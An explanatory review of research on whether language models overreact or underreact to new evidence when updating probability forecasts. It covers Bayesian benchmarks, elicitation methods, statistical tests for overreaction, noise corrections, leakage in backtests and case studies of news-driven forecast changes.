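# Do language models overreact to vivid recent evidence when updating probability estimates?

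## What it means to overreact to evidence

Belief updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence. A forecaster overreacts by changing the probability more than the evidence warrants, and underreacts by changing it less. If a forecaster raises an event's probability from 10% to 25% after reading the news, whether that is an overreaction depends on how large a change the news justified. The usual benchmark is Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory that determines how much a given piece of evidence should change a given probability.

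Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents. People use these models to forecast elections and markets, weigh up medical cases and plan experiments, where evidence arrives piece by piece. A model that answers from retrieved news articles is in much the same position, even if it gets them all in one prompt. As Jhang points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a long prompt often amounts, for any one claim, to a sequence of sentences that strengthen it, weaken it or report evidence about it. The worry is that a dramatic item late in the sequence can outweigh both the earlier evidence and what the model learned in training.

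Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, describe what seems to be an overreaction. They asked a model whether the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, would be above 6050 on June 13. Without news, the model correctly answered no, reasoning that the index was struggling to pass 6000 and had few trading days left. When given snippets from the preceding days about "record highs", it switched to yes with a confidence of 0.54. The new answer was wrong, but it is harder to say whether the switch was an overreaction, because a 54% forecast should be wrong nearly half the time, and good news about an index close to the threshold is some evidence that it will cross.

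*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tracked how models' estimates of patients' ventilation risk changed with new evidence. Strong evidence of worsening moved the estimates 19.65 percentage points further than matched evidence of improvement. A bad reading followed by an equally strong good one would therefore tend to leave the estimate higher than it started.

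### Odds, likelihood ratios and log-odds

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Call the claim H and the evidence E. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The prior is the probability held before the evidence, and the posterior is the probability held after it. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim H is true. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains as a measure of how much better the claim predicts the evidence than its denial does. The formula comes from writing Bayes' theorem for H and for not-H, then dividing the first by the second. This cancels the overall probability of the evidence, which is hard to know for something like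 a particular headline.

Suppose the prior probability of a claim is 10%, and a report arrives that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The report raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, so the posterior is 25%. A model that answers 40% has overreacted. Its answer implies odds of 2:3, which is six times the prior odds, so it has treated the likelihood ratio as 6 instead of 3. A model that answers 18% has treated the ratio as about 2 and has underreacted.

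Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, where the unit is the bit, a probability of 10% has log-odds of −3.17. A likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.58, which gives −1.58, the log-odds of 25%. The model that answered 40% moved 2.58 bits, one bit too many. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, recommends this scale mainly because it gives a better grasp of "strength of evidence". The same evidence changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability.

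The same evidence can move a probability by different numbers of percentage points, depending on where it starts. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises 10% to 25%, 50% to 75% and 90% to 96%, so a model that moves 25 points in one case and 6 in another may be treating the evidence the same way. This matters for the clinical result, since an estimate that is already low has little room to fall. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* therefore also measured each revision relative to the room the estimate had to move. Unequal room contributed to the asymmetry for subtle evidence, where the raw gap was just under 5 points, but the stronger response to bad news remained after the correction for moderate and strong evidence.

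### What a report shows, and when it arrives

A report can be striking and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about a minister "on the brink" in 60% of weeks, whether or not the minister is about to resign. The story is equally probable either way, so it should not change the odds of a resignation, however lurid the details. If the story ran in 60% of the weeks before a resignation and 40% of other weeks, the ratio would be 1.5, and a prior of 10% should rise to about 14%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false.

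Wording can legitimately matter, though, when it carries information about the source. Jhang gave models the same sentence in two frames, "Here is something else you learned" and "Someone said that", and found that the second moved their probabilities less in 13 of 15 model configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. A Bayesian would also discount hearsay, because people sometimes repeat things that are false. Jhang's sentences are labeled with the direction in which they should move a belief but not with how far, so the experiment can't show whether the discount was the right size.

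The order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final probability. Suppose the prior is 10% and there are two independent reports, one with a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour and one with a ratio of 1/2, which counts against. If the favourable report comes first, the probability rises to 40% and then falls to 25%. If it comes second, the probability falls to about 5% and then rises to 25%. The result is the same because the prior odds are multiplied by the same two ratios in either case. If the reports are not independent, for example because the second copies the first, each ratio has to account for any earlier report, but the joint probability of the two is still the same in either order.

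Newer information can deserve more weight because the world changes. A reading of the S&P 500 from June 12 is much better evidence of its level on June 13 than a reading from March is. To a Bayesian, the June reading has the larger likelihood ratio wherever it appears in the prompt. So shuffling a set of dated articles should not change a model's forecast, though changing their dates might justify a different one.

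It helps to distinguish some properties that often occur together in the news. The likelihood ratio measures the diagnostic value of evidence. Salience covers the features that draw attention, such as drama or detail, apart from what the report shows about the claim. A recency effect is the extra weight evidence gets because it comes late in the sequence. The snippets about record highs in Karkar and Chopra's example were recent, excited in tone and somewhat diagnostic, so we can't tell from the example alone which of these moved the model. Separating them takes an experiment that changes one and holds the others constant, for instance by reversing the order of the same articles or by rewriting an excited report in neutral prose without changing the facts.

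### Getting a probability out of a model

All of this assumes that a model has a probability to update. Researchers obtain that probability in several ways, and their choice of method can affect the result.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for a number. Users see these verbalized probabilities, but they are coarse and cluster near the extremes. Jhang notes that a model that has already answered 100% cannot move up, so supporting evidence will seem to have no effect. Asking for five candidate estimates with weights, and averaging them, reduced the share of answers at the endpoints in all 15 configurations, though in most of them it also made the average movement smaller. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, had models answer on a scale from 1 to 10, which may be too coarse to show a change of three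 percentage points when the evidence calls for one.

The probabilities that models state are also noisy. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 and three other models of that generation the same question five times each. The answers varied without any new information, most of all in the middle of the range. The difference between a "before" answer and an "after" answer therefore includes some of this noise, and a single large jump may be only noise.

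A second method uses the probabilities that a language model computes at each step for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, provided researchers have access to them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks the model whether a candidate animal fits a series of questions and answers, takes the probabilities of the replies "Yes" and "No", and scales the two to sum to 1. It does this only for models that answer without a reasoning phase; reasoning models have to state a number. Yuan and colleagues instead average token probabilities over the whole generated answer. That average reflects the model's confidence in its wording as much as the probability it assigns to the event, and they report that it is sensitive to prompt length and text-generation settings. They found that neither of their two methods was clearly better.

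The third way is to have another model read the answer and assign the number. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used a "judge" model such as GPT-4o to score the belief expressed at the start and end of a piece of reasoning. This works on open-ended questions where the first model never states a figure, but the scores depend on how the judge interprets phrases like "fairly likely". The results were consistent across the several judges they tried. The models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also proposed experiments, which allowed a further check. The beliefs that a judge read from their reasoning agreed strongly with the beliefs implied by those experiments.

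Studies differ on how much the choice of method matters. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected 16 different responses, including bets, yes-or-no decisions and probability reports, from each model on each of several hundred cases, and fitted a single underlying degree of belief to them. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the fitted belief's predictive power, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), however, cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. The two results are compatible, since a number can predict a model's decisions well and still be too high. But the method can change a measurement. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large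 Language Models* (2026) fitted the same coefficient to GPT-5.2's probabilities both ways and got a median of about 1.06 from stated numbers and 0.80 from token probabilities. That comparison used only 30 problems, so the gap is a reason for caution but little more.

A model also may not have a single belief to find. Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about the same case several times before asking for a probability, and about half of the variation in the answers was due to which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. He et al. avoid the philosophical question by using "belief" only for what a model expresses in its output. Below, "belief" likewise means a probability obtained from a model by one of these methods, with no claim about an inner state.

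### Conservatism and base-rate neglect in people

Decades before language models existed, psychologists compared people's probability judgments with Bayes' theorem and reached two findings that seem to conflict.

One is conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people's probabilities usually changed by less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, an essay from 1968, called such changes orderly but "insufficient in amount", and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their beliefs as much as one observation should. At that rate, evidence that should raise a belief from 10% to 25% would raise it to between 12% and 16%.

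Base-rate neglect is a form of overreaction in which people give too little weight to what they knew before the new evidence. In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read a description of a man drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers, then judged how likely he was to be an engineer. Across five descriptions, the average answer was 55% when engineers made up 70% of the group and 50% when they made up 30%. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that he was an engineer should have been 5.4 times as high in the first case as in the second.

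Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, express the second finding as a formula in which the person gives the new evidence its full weight but multiplies the prior log-odds by some number α below 1. Under this formula, a single answer can't show whether a model overweighted the evidence or underweighted its prior. The model that went from 10% to 40% on a likelihood ratio of 3 may have treated the ratio as 6, but a model that read the ratio correctly and gave its prior a weight of 0.68 would also have answered 40%. The two errors would need different remedies.

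Neglecting the prior can shift a belief even when the evidence is uninformative. Benjamin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Griffin and Tversky in which people started from a 90% chance that a coin favoured heads and then learned that ten spins had produced five heads. In that setup, the result had a likelihood ratio of 1, yet the median answer dropped to 60%. When each posterior serves as the prior for the next report, the neglect also compounds. Older evidence loses weight again at every step, which creates a recency effect even if no one finds the latest report especially vivid.

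Both findings can be true of the same people. Benjamin and colleagues also report pooled results from experiments with sequences of evidence, in which people gave new evidence a weight of 0.53 and the prior a weight of 0.88. A Bayesian would give both a weight of 1. In the running example, people's weights would move the estimate from 10% to about 21%, a mild underreaction. With a stronger prior and weaker evidence, the same weights would move the estimate too far.

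Researchers disagree about language models in similar ways. Karkar and Chopra hold that models overreact, letting recent headlines and rumours displace a sounder estimate. Yuan and colleagues hold that models underreact, shifting much less than human forecasters do as news comes in, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found updates smaller than Bayes' theorem requires in every model it tested. The third view is that neither label fits in general, because the error varies with the evidence and the model. For example, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that advice against a model's answer shifted its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have shifted an ideal Bayesian's, while advice in favour shifted it only about 1.1 times as far.

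## How belief updating is measured

To call an update too large, researchers need a standard for how large it should have been, and those who disagree about language models have often used different standards. Karkar and Chopra looked at whether forecasts came true, while Yuan and colleagues looked at how far human forecasters moved their estimates. Two other benchmarks are the exact Bayesian answer, which is available only in artificial tasks, and the model's own estimates of how probable the evidence is. Some statistical tests need no right answer, because they look for patterns that a Bayesian's beliefs would not show on average.

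### What each benchmark can show

Artificial tasks give the clearest measure of overreaction because researchers design the process that produces the evidence. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave a model number series in which each value equals the previous one times a fixed persistence ρ, plus a random shock. The best forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest one. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, the right answer is 30, and a model that answers 40 has given the latest value too much weight. The model is given 40 past values but not ρ, so even an ideal forecaster would have to estimate ρ and would be slightly off. A bigger limitation is that news reports don't come with known likelihood ratios, and how a model handles bare numbers may poorly predict how it handles headlines.

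When the evidence has no known likelihood ratio, researchers can ask the model how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then check whether the model's posterior fits those estimates. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, uses this kind of comparison. This method works for any text, but it tests only consistency. A model that moves from 10% to 40% because it estimates a headline's likelihood ratio at 6 is coherent, even if the real ratio is 3.

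Human forecasters are a natural comparison for real events, but people aren't Bayesian either. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, analysed 593,218 probability assessments by 3,408 volunteers about 291 geopolitical events. By a measure explained below, the volunteers' beliefs moved about 20% too much. It also matters whether a model is compared with individuals or with their average. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, studied professional forecasts of 22 economic series and found that individuals mostly overreacted to news while the average forecast mostly underreacted. They attribute this to dispersed information. Each forecaster overreacts to their own information but doesn't react to information that only others have, so the average lags behind. A model that moves more than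 the average forecast could therefore be closer to the right answer than that average.

Comparing a model's forecasts with human forecasts can also be circular. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that human forecasts from prediction platforms may be in a model's training data or search results, in which case the model can match the crowd by copying it.

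Updates can also be judged by the outcome, which is objective but provides very little information about any single update. A forecaster who starts at 10% and sees a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to 25%. If the prior was sound, the event will still fail to happen in three out of four such cases. In those cases, the correct update worsens the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and an outcome coded 0 or 1, from 0.01 to 0.0625.

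Over many such cases, the correct forecast has a better average score than staying at 10%, 0.1875 against 0.21. But a forecaster who overreacted and went to 40% would also average 0.21. So a poor average score after an update suggests that the update was the wrong size, but not whether it was too large or too small.

A test also needs many cases that are independent of one another. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about 2025 that all depend on who wins the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who treats one winner as certain has a good chance of ranking first, while one who averages over both possible results does not. Two hundred such questions are much weaker evidence than two hundred unrelated ones.

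Calibration, another common check on outcomes, can miss overreaction to recent evidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin imagine someone who is estimating the probability that a claim is true but forgets every signal except the latest. If the claim starts at even odds and each signal is right 75% of the time, this person will say 75% or 25%, depending on the latest signal. These estimates will be perfectly calibrated even though they keep swinging back and forth.

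### Predicting the update from the prior

If a Bayesian expects tomorrow's news to raise her probability estimate, she should raise it now. Her expected next estimate, given everything she knows so far, therefore equals her current one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

An example from Augenblick and Rabin illustrates the property. A claim has a prior of 20%, and a signal about it is right 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 4 when the signal is favourable and 1/4 when it is unfavourable. A favourable signal, which has a 32% chance of occurring, raises a Bayesian's estimate to 50%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 5.9%. Weighted by their chances, the two posteriors average exactly 20%, her prior. The other rows of the table show the effect of doubling or halving the weight on the signal or the prior, measured in log-odds.

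| Weighting | After a favourable signal | After an unfavourable signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Signal doubled | 80% | 1.5% | 26.6% |
| Prior halved | 67% | 11.1% | 28.9% |
| Signal halved | 33% | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| Prior doubled | 20% | 1.5% | 7.4% |

Someone who gives a signal twice its proper weight overreacts to good and bad news alike, but a belief that starts at 20% has much more room to rise than to fall, so the average belief after the signal is higher. If the belief starts at 80%, the average is lower. Overreacting to the signal or neglecting the prior therefore moves beliefs towards 50% on average, while underreacting or giving the prior too much weight moves them away from it.

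The Martingale Score of He and colleagues measures this pull across a set of questions. They fit a straight line to the changes in belief:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The score M is the estimated slope, the covariance of the changes with the priors divided by the variance of the priors. It should be zero for a Bayesian. A score of +0.05 means that a prior 10 points higher tends to come with an update half a point higher. He et al. call positive scores entrenchment and found them in most of their tests. They studied how beliefs changed during a model's own reasoning and left the response to new outside evidence for later work.

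The slope β₁ is easy to misread on its own. If β₀ is −0.1 and β₁ is +0.1, a belief of 70% falls by 3 points and a belief of 20% falls by 8, so the slope is positive even though the first belief moved toward 50%. A model that added 5 points to every probability would have a slope of zero, although its updates would be entirely predictable. A model that never changed its estimates would also have a slope of zero, so a slope near zero doesn't show that a model responds to evidence.

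Overconfident starting beliefs can also make a model appear to overreact, even when it updates correctly. Suppose a model says 90% about claims that are true 70% of the time, and 10% about claims that are true 30% of the time. For each claim, it then sees one signal that is right 80% of the time, and it multiplies the odds correctly. The claims at 90% receive more unfavourable signals than the model expects, so its average belief in them falls to 86.6%. Its average belief in the others rises to 13.4%. The slope of the change in belief against the starting belief is therefore −0.08, which this measure counts as overreaction.

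### Movement without a gain in certainty

The test that Augenblick and Rabin propose starts from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind for good reasons should, on average, be learning something. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a belief that starts at p₀ and ends at p_T:

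excess movement = Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² − [p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

Suppose a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and then to 0.8 again. Each change is 0.3, or 0.09 when squared, and the three squared changes add up to a movement of 0.27. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09, so the excess movement is 0.18.

For a single change from p to q, the formula simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). A Bayesian's expected q is p, so her expected excess is zero. The simplified form also shows that the test detects the same pull towards 50% as the Martingale Score does. In the example, all the excess comes from the fall from 0.8 back to 0.5, because 2p − 1 is zero for any change that starts at 0.5.

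This path alone is not evidence of overreaction. A Bayesian would follow it if she saw three independent signals, each right 80% of the time, that were favourable, unfavourable and favourable, in that order. Once she reaches 0.8, she has a 32% chance of an unfavourable signal, which produces an excess of 0.18, and a 68% chance of a favourable one, which takes her to 0.94 and produces an excess of about −0.085. Weighted by their probabilities, the two excesses average to zero. A researcher who selects paths that swing back will find apparent overreaction even in a forecaster who updates correctly, so the evidence has to be an average over many paths, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

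A single series of forecasts can suggest overreaction only if it moves a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a Bayesian belief starts at 0.5 and continues until the truth is known, its movement (the sum of its squared changes) has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. A belief swinging between 0.5 and 0.8 would need about 23 changes to reach that total. A single steady series can't show underreaction, because there is no similar lower limit on movement. For example, if a candidate will lose the election at the first gaffe and win otherwise, each day without one should raise the chance of victory only slightly, so a Bayesian belief can rise to certainty with almost no movement.

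Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across a collection of paths before relying on the standard significance test. Reaching that total takes 34 changes of 30 percentage points or 1,200 changes of 5 points, so a small study of a model that makes small updates may not have enough data. They also report the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction, which should be 1. The human forecasters' ratio was 1.20, meaning that movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%.

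The test can miss errors too. A model that always jumped from 50% to 75%, whatever the news, would pass, because changes from 50% contribute nothing to its result. Someone who misses or ignores a signal also passes. Opposite errors can cancel. In betting-market prices for sports events, Augenblick and Rabin found overreaction early in the events and underreaction later, which nearly balanced overall.

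A positive average also doesn't show whether the forecaster overweighted the evidence or neglected the prior. In principle, researchers could distinguish the two over a long series of signals, because someone who overweights the signals becomes more certain than a Bayesian would, while someone who keeps discounting her prior stays less certain. But to make that comparison, researchers need to know what a Bayesian would have believed, so they again have to use artificial tasks.

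### Forecast errors and revisions

When a model forecasts a quantity, such as inflation or the next value of a series, there is usually no p(1 − p) to compare its movement with. A jump from 1 to 99 is huge if the outcome must lie between 0 and 100, and trivial if it could be in the millions. Economists instead check whether revisions predict errors, using a regression that Bordalo and colleagues credit to Coibion and Gorodnichenko:

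outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + error

If a forecaster raises a growth forecast from 1% to 3%, and growth in such cases averages 2.2%, the revision is 2 points and the average forecast error is −0.8 points, so b is −0.8/2, or −0.4. Revisions tend to overshoot when b is negative and fall short when it is positive. For a Bayesian, b is zero, because if her revisions predicted her errors, she could have used them to make better forecasts.

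Gao and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. In each round they showed it the latest 40 values and asked it to forecast the next two, so consecutive rounds gave them an old and a new forecast of the same value. The estimated b was negative at every level of persistence, from −0.456 when ρ was 0 to −0.260 when ρ was 1.

The figure for ρ = 0 shows that b can be a poor measure of how serious an overreaction is. At that setting the series is pure noise around zero, so the right forecast is always zero. If a forecaster instead predicts some fraction k of the latest value for both future periods, the formula gives b = −k²/(k² + k²), which is −0.5 whether k is 0.9 or 0.01. A b close to −0.5 is good evidence that the model responded to noise, but measuring how much it responded requires comparing its forecasts directly with the right forecast.

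### Why noise looks like overreaction

In all three tests, random error in the measured beliefs makes a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. Suppose a model's true belief is 70%, but it once answers 76%. If that belief doesn't change, its next answer will on average be 70%, so the measured belief will seem to rise too high and then fall back. Similarly, an answer that is too low will on average be followed by a higher one.

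The size of the effect on the Martingale Score follows from its formula. Write each measured belief as the true belief plus an independent error with variance σ², and call the variance of the true beliefs V. The error in the prior raises the measured prior and lowers the measured change by the same amount, so it contributes −σ² to their covariance. A Bayesian's true changes contribute nothing, which leaves:

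expected slope = −σ² / (V + σ²)

If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors a standard deviation of 0.06, this is −0.0036/0.0436, or about −0.08. That is as large as the overconfident model's earlier score, even though this agent makes no mistakes. Independent noise biases the score only downward, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues report, and it may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

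Excess movement rises by 2σ² with every update, because each measured change contains the errors in two estimates. With the same noise, that is 0.0072 per update, or 0.072 over ten updates, nearly as much as the reduction in uncertainty when an estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.8. In the regression of errors on revisions, a forecast that is too high by chance makes the revision larger and the forecast error more negative, which again pushes b below zero. Bordalo and colleagues compared revisions of forecasts for one date with errors in forecasts for another, so that the same chance error could not affect both, and still found overreaction.

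Small errors in measuring beliefs have little effect on the movement ratio. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, noise raised the ratio from 1 to 1.022 when 95% of readings of a 50% belief fell within a band 10 points wide, and to 1.084 when the band was 20 points wide. The band would have to be almost 50 points wide to produce the human forecasters' ratio of 1.20, and Augenblick and Rabin consider that much noise implausible. Measurement noise needs to be checked separately for language models, because their answers to a repeated question can vary a good deal.

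*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* corrects both belief statistics. For the slope, it brings in the belief from one step earlier as what statisticians call an instrument, a variable that is related to the true prior but not to the error in measuring it:

corrected slope = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

Here bₜ is the measured belief at step t. The error in bₜ₋₁ is unrelated to the errors in bₜ and bₜ₊₁, so on average it doesn't affect either covariance.

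The correction to excess movement relies on consecutive changes sharing an error. If one reading is too high, the change before it is too large and the change after it is too small by the same amount. A rational agent's true changes are uncorrelated, so any negative correlation between the measured changes must come from these shared errors. Multiplying the average product of consecutive changes by −2 gives an estimate of 2σ², the amount that noise adds per update. The paper subtracts this estimate, or nothing if the estimate is negative.

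To test the corrections, the researchers simulated a Bayesian and added about as much noise as they had estimated in their language-model data. Over 300 runs, the slope was −0.035 and the excess was +0.024 per step before correction, so both wrongly indicated overreaction. After correction, they were +0.002 and −0.001, neither distinguishable from zero. The actual language-model data still showed signs of overreaction after correction.

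The method needs at least three measurements in a row, so it can't correct the results of a study with only one answer before the evidence and one after. It also assumes that errors average zero and are independent from step to step. Neither assumption quite holds near 0% and 100%, where a reading can err in only one direction, though the corrections also worked in a simulation with many beliefs near those limits. If a model overreacts and then corrects itself, its successive true changes will also be negatively correlated, and the correction to excess movement will remove some of the real overreaction along with the noise.

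Augenblick and Rabin suggest that if large random fluctuations are changes in what a person actually believes, it may be fair to conclude that the person isn't Bayesian, and the same could be said of a language model. Averaging several answers at each step reduces this random variation. That is a sensible way to study how the model responds to evidence, but it makes the model look steadier than it is for a user who asks only once.

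### Leaked outcomes and selected questions

Waiting for real events to resolve takes months, so researchers often use backtesting, in which they ask a model about past events and try to limit it to information from before each event. Paleka and colleagues show that this restriction can easily fail. When they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to earlier months, they still got a page, dated January 2024, that mentioned the prize. A model that read such a page and jumped to near certainty would be responding correctly, but a researcher who thought the model had seen ordinary news might count the jump as overreaction or as skilled forecasting.

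Leaks from training data can instead make a model appear to underreact. If the model has already picked up hints of the outcome, its prior will be close to the truth and the news will hardly change its estimate. Developers publish knowledge cutoff dates, but these are only approximate. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, yet it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15 of that year after researchers told it that its cutoff was November. The description may have been a guess, since newspapers had already reported that a meeting was planned. Paleka and colleagues regard a model's release date as a safer limit than the published cutoff.

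A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the date of the test, even without any leaked text. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021, but a model tested on it in 2025 could deduce from the date that the answer is no. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a data set by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, had answers that could be deduced this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

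Another problem is that questions generated from news articles can give away their answers, because news is mostly about things that happened. One question in a data set by Dai, Teehan and Ren asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any articles to read, and it answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

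This kind of selection can distort the measurement of updating as well as the accuracy scores. If every event in the data set happened, a Bayesian who was unaware of the selection and saw the signal that is right 80% of the time would move on average from 20% to 41%, and from 80% to 85%. Because low beliefs rise so much more than high ones, her Martingale Score would be about −0.26, which would suggest strong overreaction even though she updated correctly on every question. Scoring by outcomes would reward any model that moved sharply towards yes. Real data sets are less lopsided, and some of their makers add versions of the questions altered so that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues consider that only a partial fix, since many of the questions remain too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

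## The case that models overreact

A language model answers a forecasting question using its training and the text in its prompt. Training should have given it a rough idea of how often governments fall in a given month, or how far a stock index moves in two days. The prompt may add a few recent articles. Those who think models overreact believe that models give these articles too much weight. The prompt rarely states the base rate, so the model has to recall it and weigh it against specific, relevant text. On this view, the model neglects what it learned in training in favor of the new text, much as people neglect base rates when given a vivid description.

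If that is right, recent news should improve a model's forecasts on subjects where its own knowledge is poor and worsen them where it is good. Irrelevant text should also change the answer. Probability estimates should shift sharply when the first evidence arrives, because that is when the model has the most prior knowledge to lose.

### Forecasts with and without news

Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. They filtered out personal and trivial questions, which left 392, and drew 150 of those, 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every question twice, once with only the question and its creation date, and once with up to ten news snippets added to the same prompt. The snippets had to predate the question, and the researchers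 removed later articles that the search filter missed.

The table adds up the four models' correct answers, so each figure is out of 100.

| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 |

With the news, every model improved on finance. GPT-4.1 improved the most, from 10 correct answers out of 25 to 17. On entertainment, three of the four models got worse, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 17 correct answers to 10. Over all 600 answers, the number correct fell slightly, from 382 to 373.

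This is roughly the pattern we would expect from displacement. News helped in the two categories where the models were least accurate without it, and did most of its harm where they had been doing reasonably well. But chance would produce some of this pattern. If the models happened to guess well in a category without news, they would probably do worse there on a second attempt, whatever they read. Each category has only 25 questions, so a single question changes a model's accuracy there by four percentage points. Combining the results of four models helps less than it seems to, because they all answered the same questions.

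GPT-5 was an exception, rising from 94 to 99 correct answers out of 150, while each of the other three models lost between three and six. All four models are now more than a year old, and these results may be out of date if stronger models make better use of news. But one model's gain of five answers is weak evidence that they do.

Accuracy is also a blunt measure of overreaction, because it reflects only whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50%. A model that went from 10% to 45% because of a rumour would lose no accuracy. Brier scores should catch such moves, but the published ones are less reliable than the counts of correct answers. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score there is 0.40. If its answers had matched its probabilities, each correct answer would have added at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, for a worst possible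 average of 0.34. The scoring may have treated some of the model's confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

Poor articles could also explain the losses. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) also concerns cases in which more news makes forecasts less accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, cites an earlier study in which the best language-model forecaster used no search and adding search reduced accuracy. But the report argues that more advanced search is critical on a wide range of markets. If so, some of the harm that Karkar and Chopra measured may come from what the search returned rather than from how the models weighed it.

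### Three forecasts that changed

Karkar and Chopra illustrate the failures with individual cases, and printed the models' reasoning for them. The reasoning doesn't always support the diagnosis.

In the S&P 500 example, which the researchers attribute to recency bias, the snippets about record highs moved the model's probability of "yes" from 34% to 54%. Without the news, the model had no information on where the index stood two trading days before the deadline, so it estimated the chance for several possible levels. It gave about 10% if the index was at 5,800, 25–40% if it was between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50–65% if it had already reached 6,000. The news reported that the index had just returned to 6,000, so the answer of 54% was within the range the model had already given for that level.

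The 54% estimate was probably still too high. If the index's daily changes have a standard deviation of about 1%, which is typical for US shares, the chance of a rise from 6,000 to above 6,050 in two days is a little under 30%. But the model made that mistake before it read any headlines, by overestimating how often the index moves that far.

The tariff case is harder to interpret because the paper gives two versions of it. The question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. According to the main text, the model switched from a correct "no" at 0.85 confidence to a wrong "yes" at 0.65 after reading headlines that a rise to 150% was likely. In the reasoning printed in the appendix, recent headlines raised the probability of "yes" from 12% to 42%, but the answer remained "no", which was correct.

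Going from 12% to 42% implies a likelihood ratio of about 5, which may not be excessive. The forecast made without news was based on the premise that a broad tariff above 150% would be nearly unprecedented in peacetime. The articles reported that the US rate had already reached as much as 145%, which is strong evidence about a threshold of 150%, even if further increases were unlikely.

A case the researchers classify as "definition drift" is better evidence of displacement. The question was whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications around then, and answered 58%. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model then took the question to be about the trucking show, reasoned that exhibitors register months before a March event, and lowered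 its forecast to 35%. Applications did open in March. The articles had no bearing on the programme, so their likelihood ratio was 1, but they still moved the forecast by 23 points. "Overweighting" is an odd term for this, since the model was by then answering a different question, but the retrieved text did displace a correct belief.

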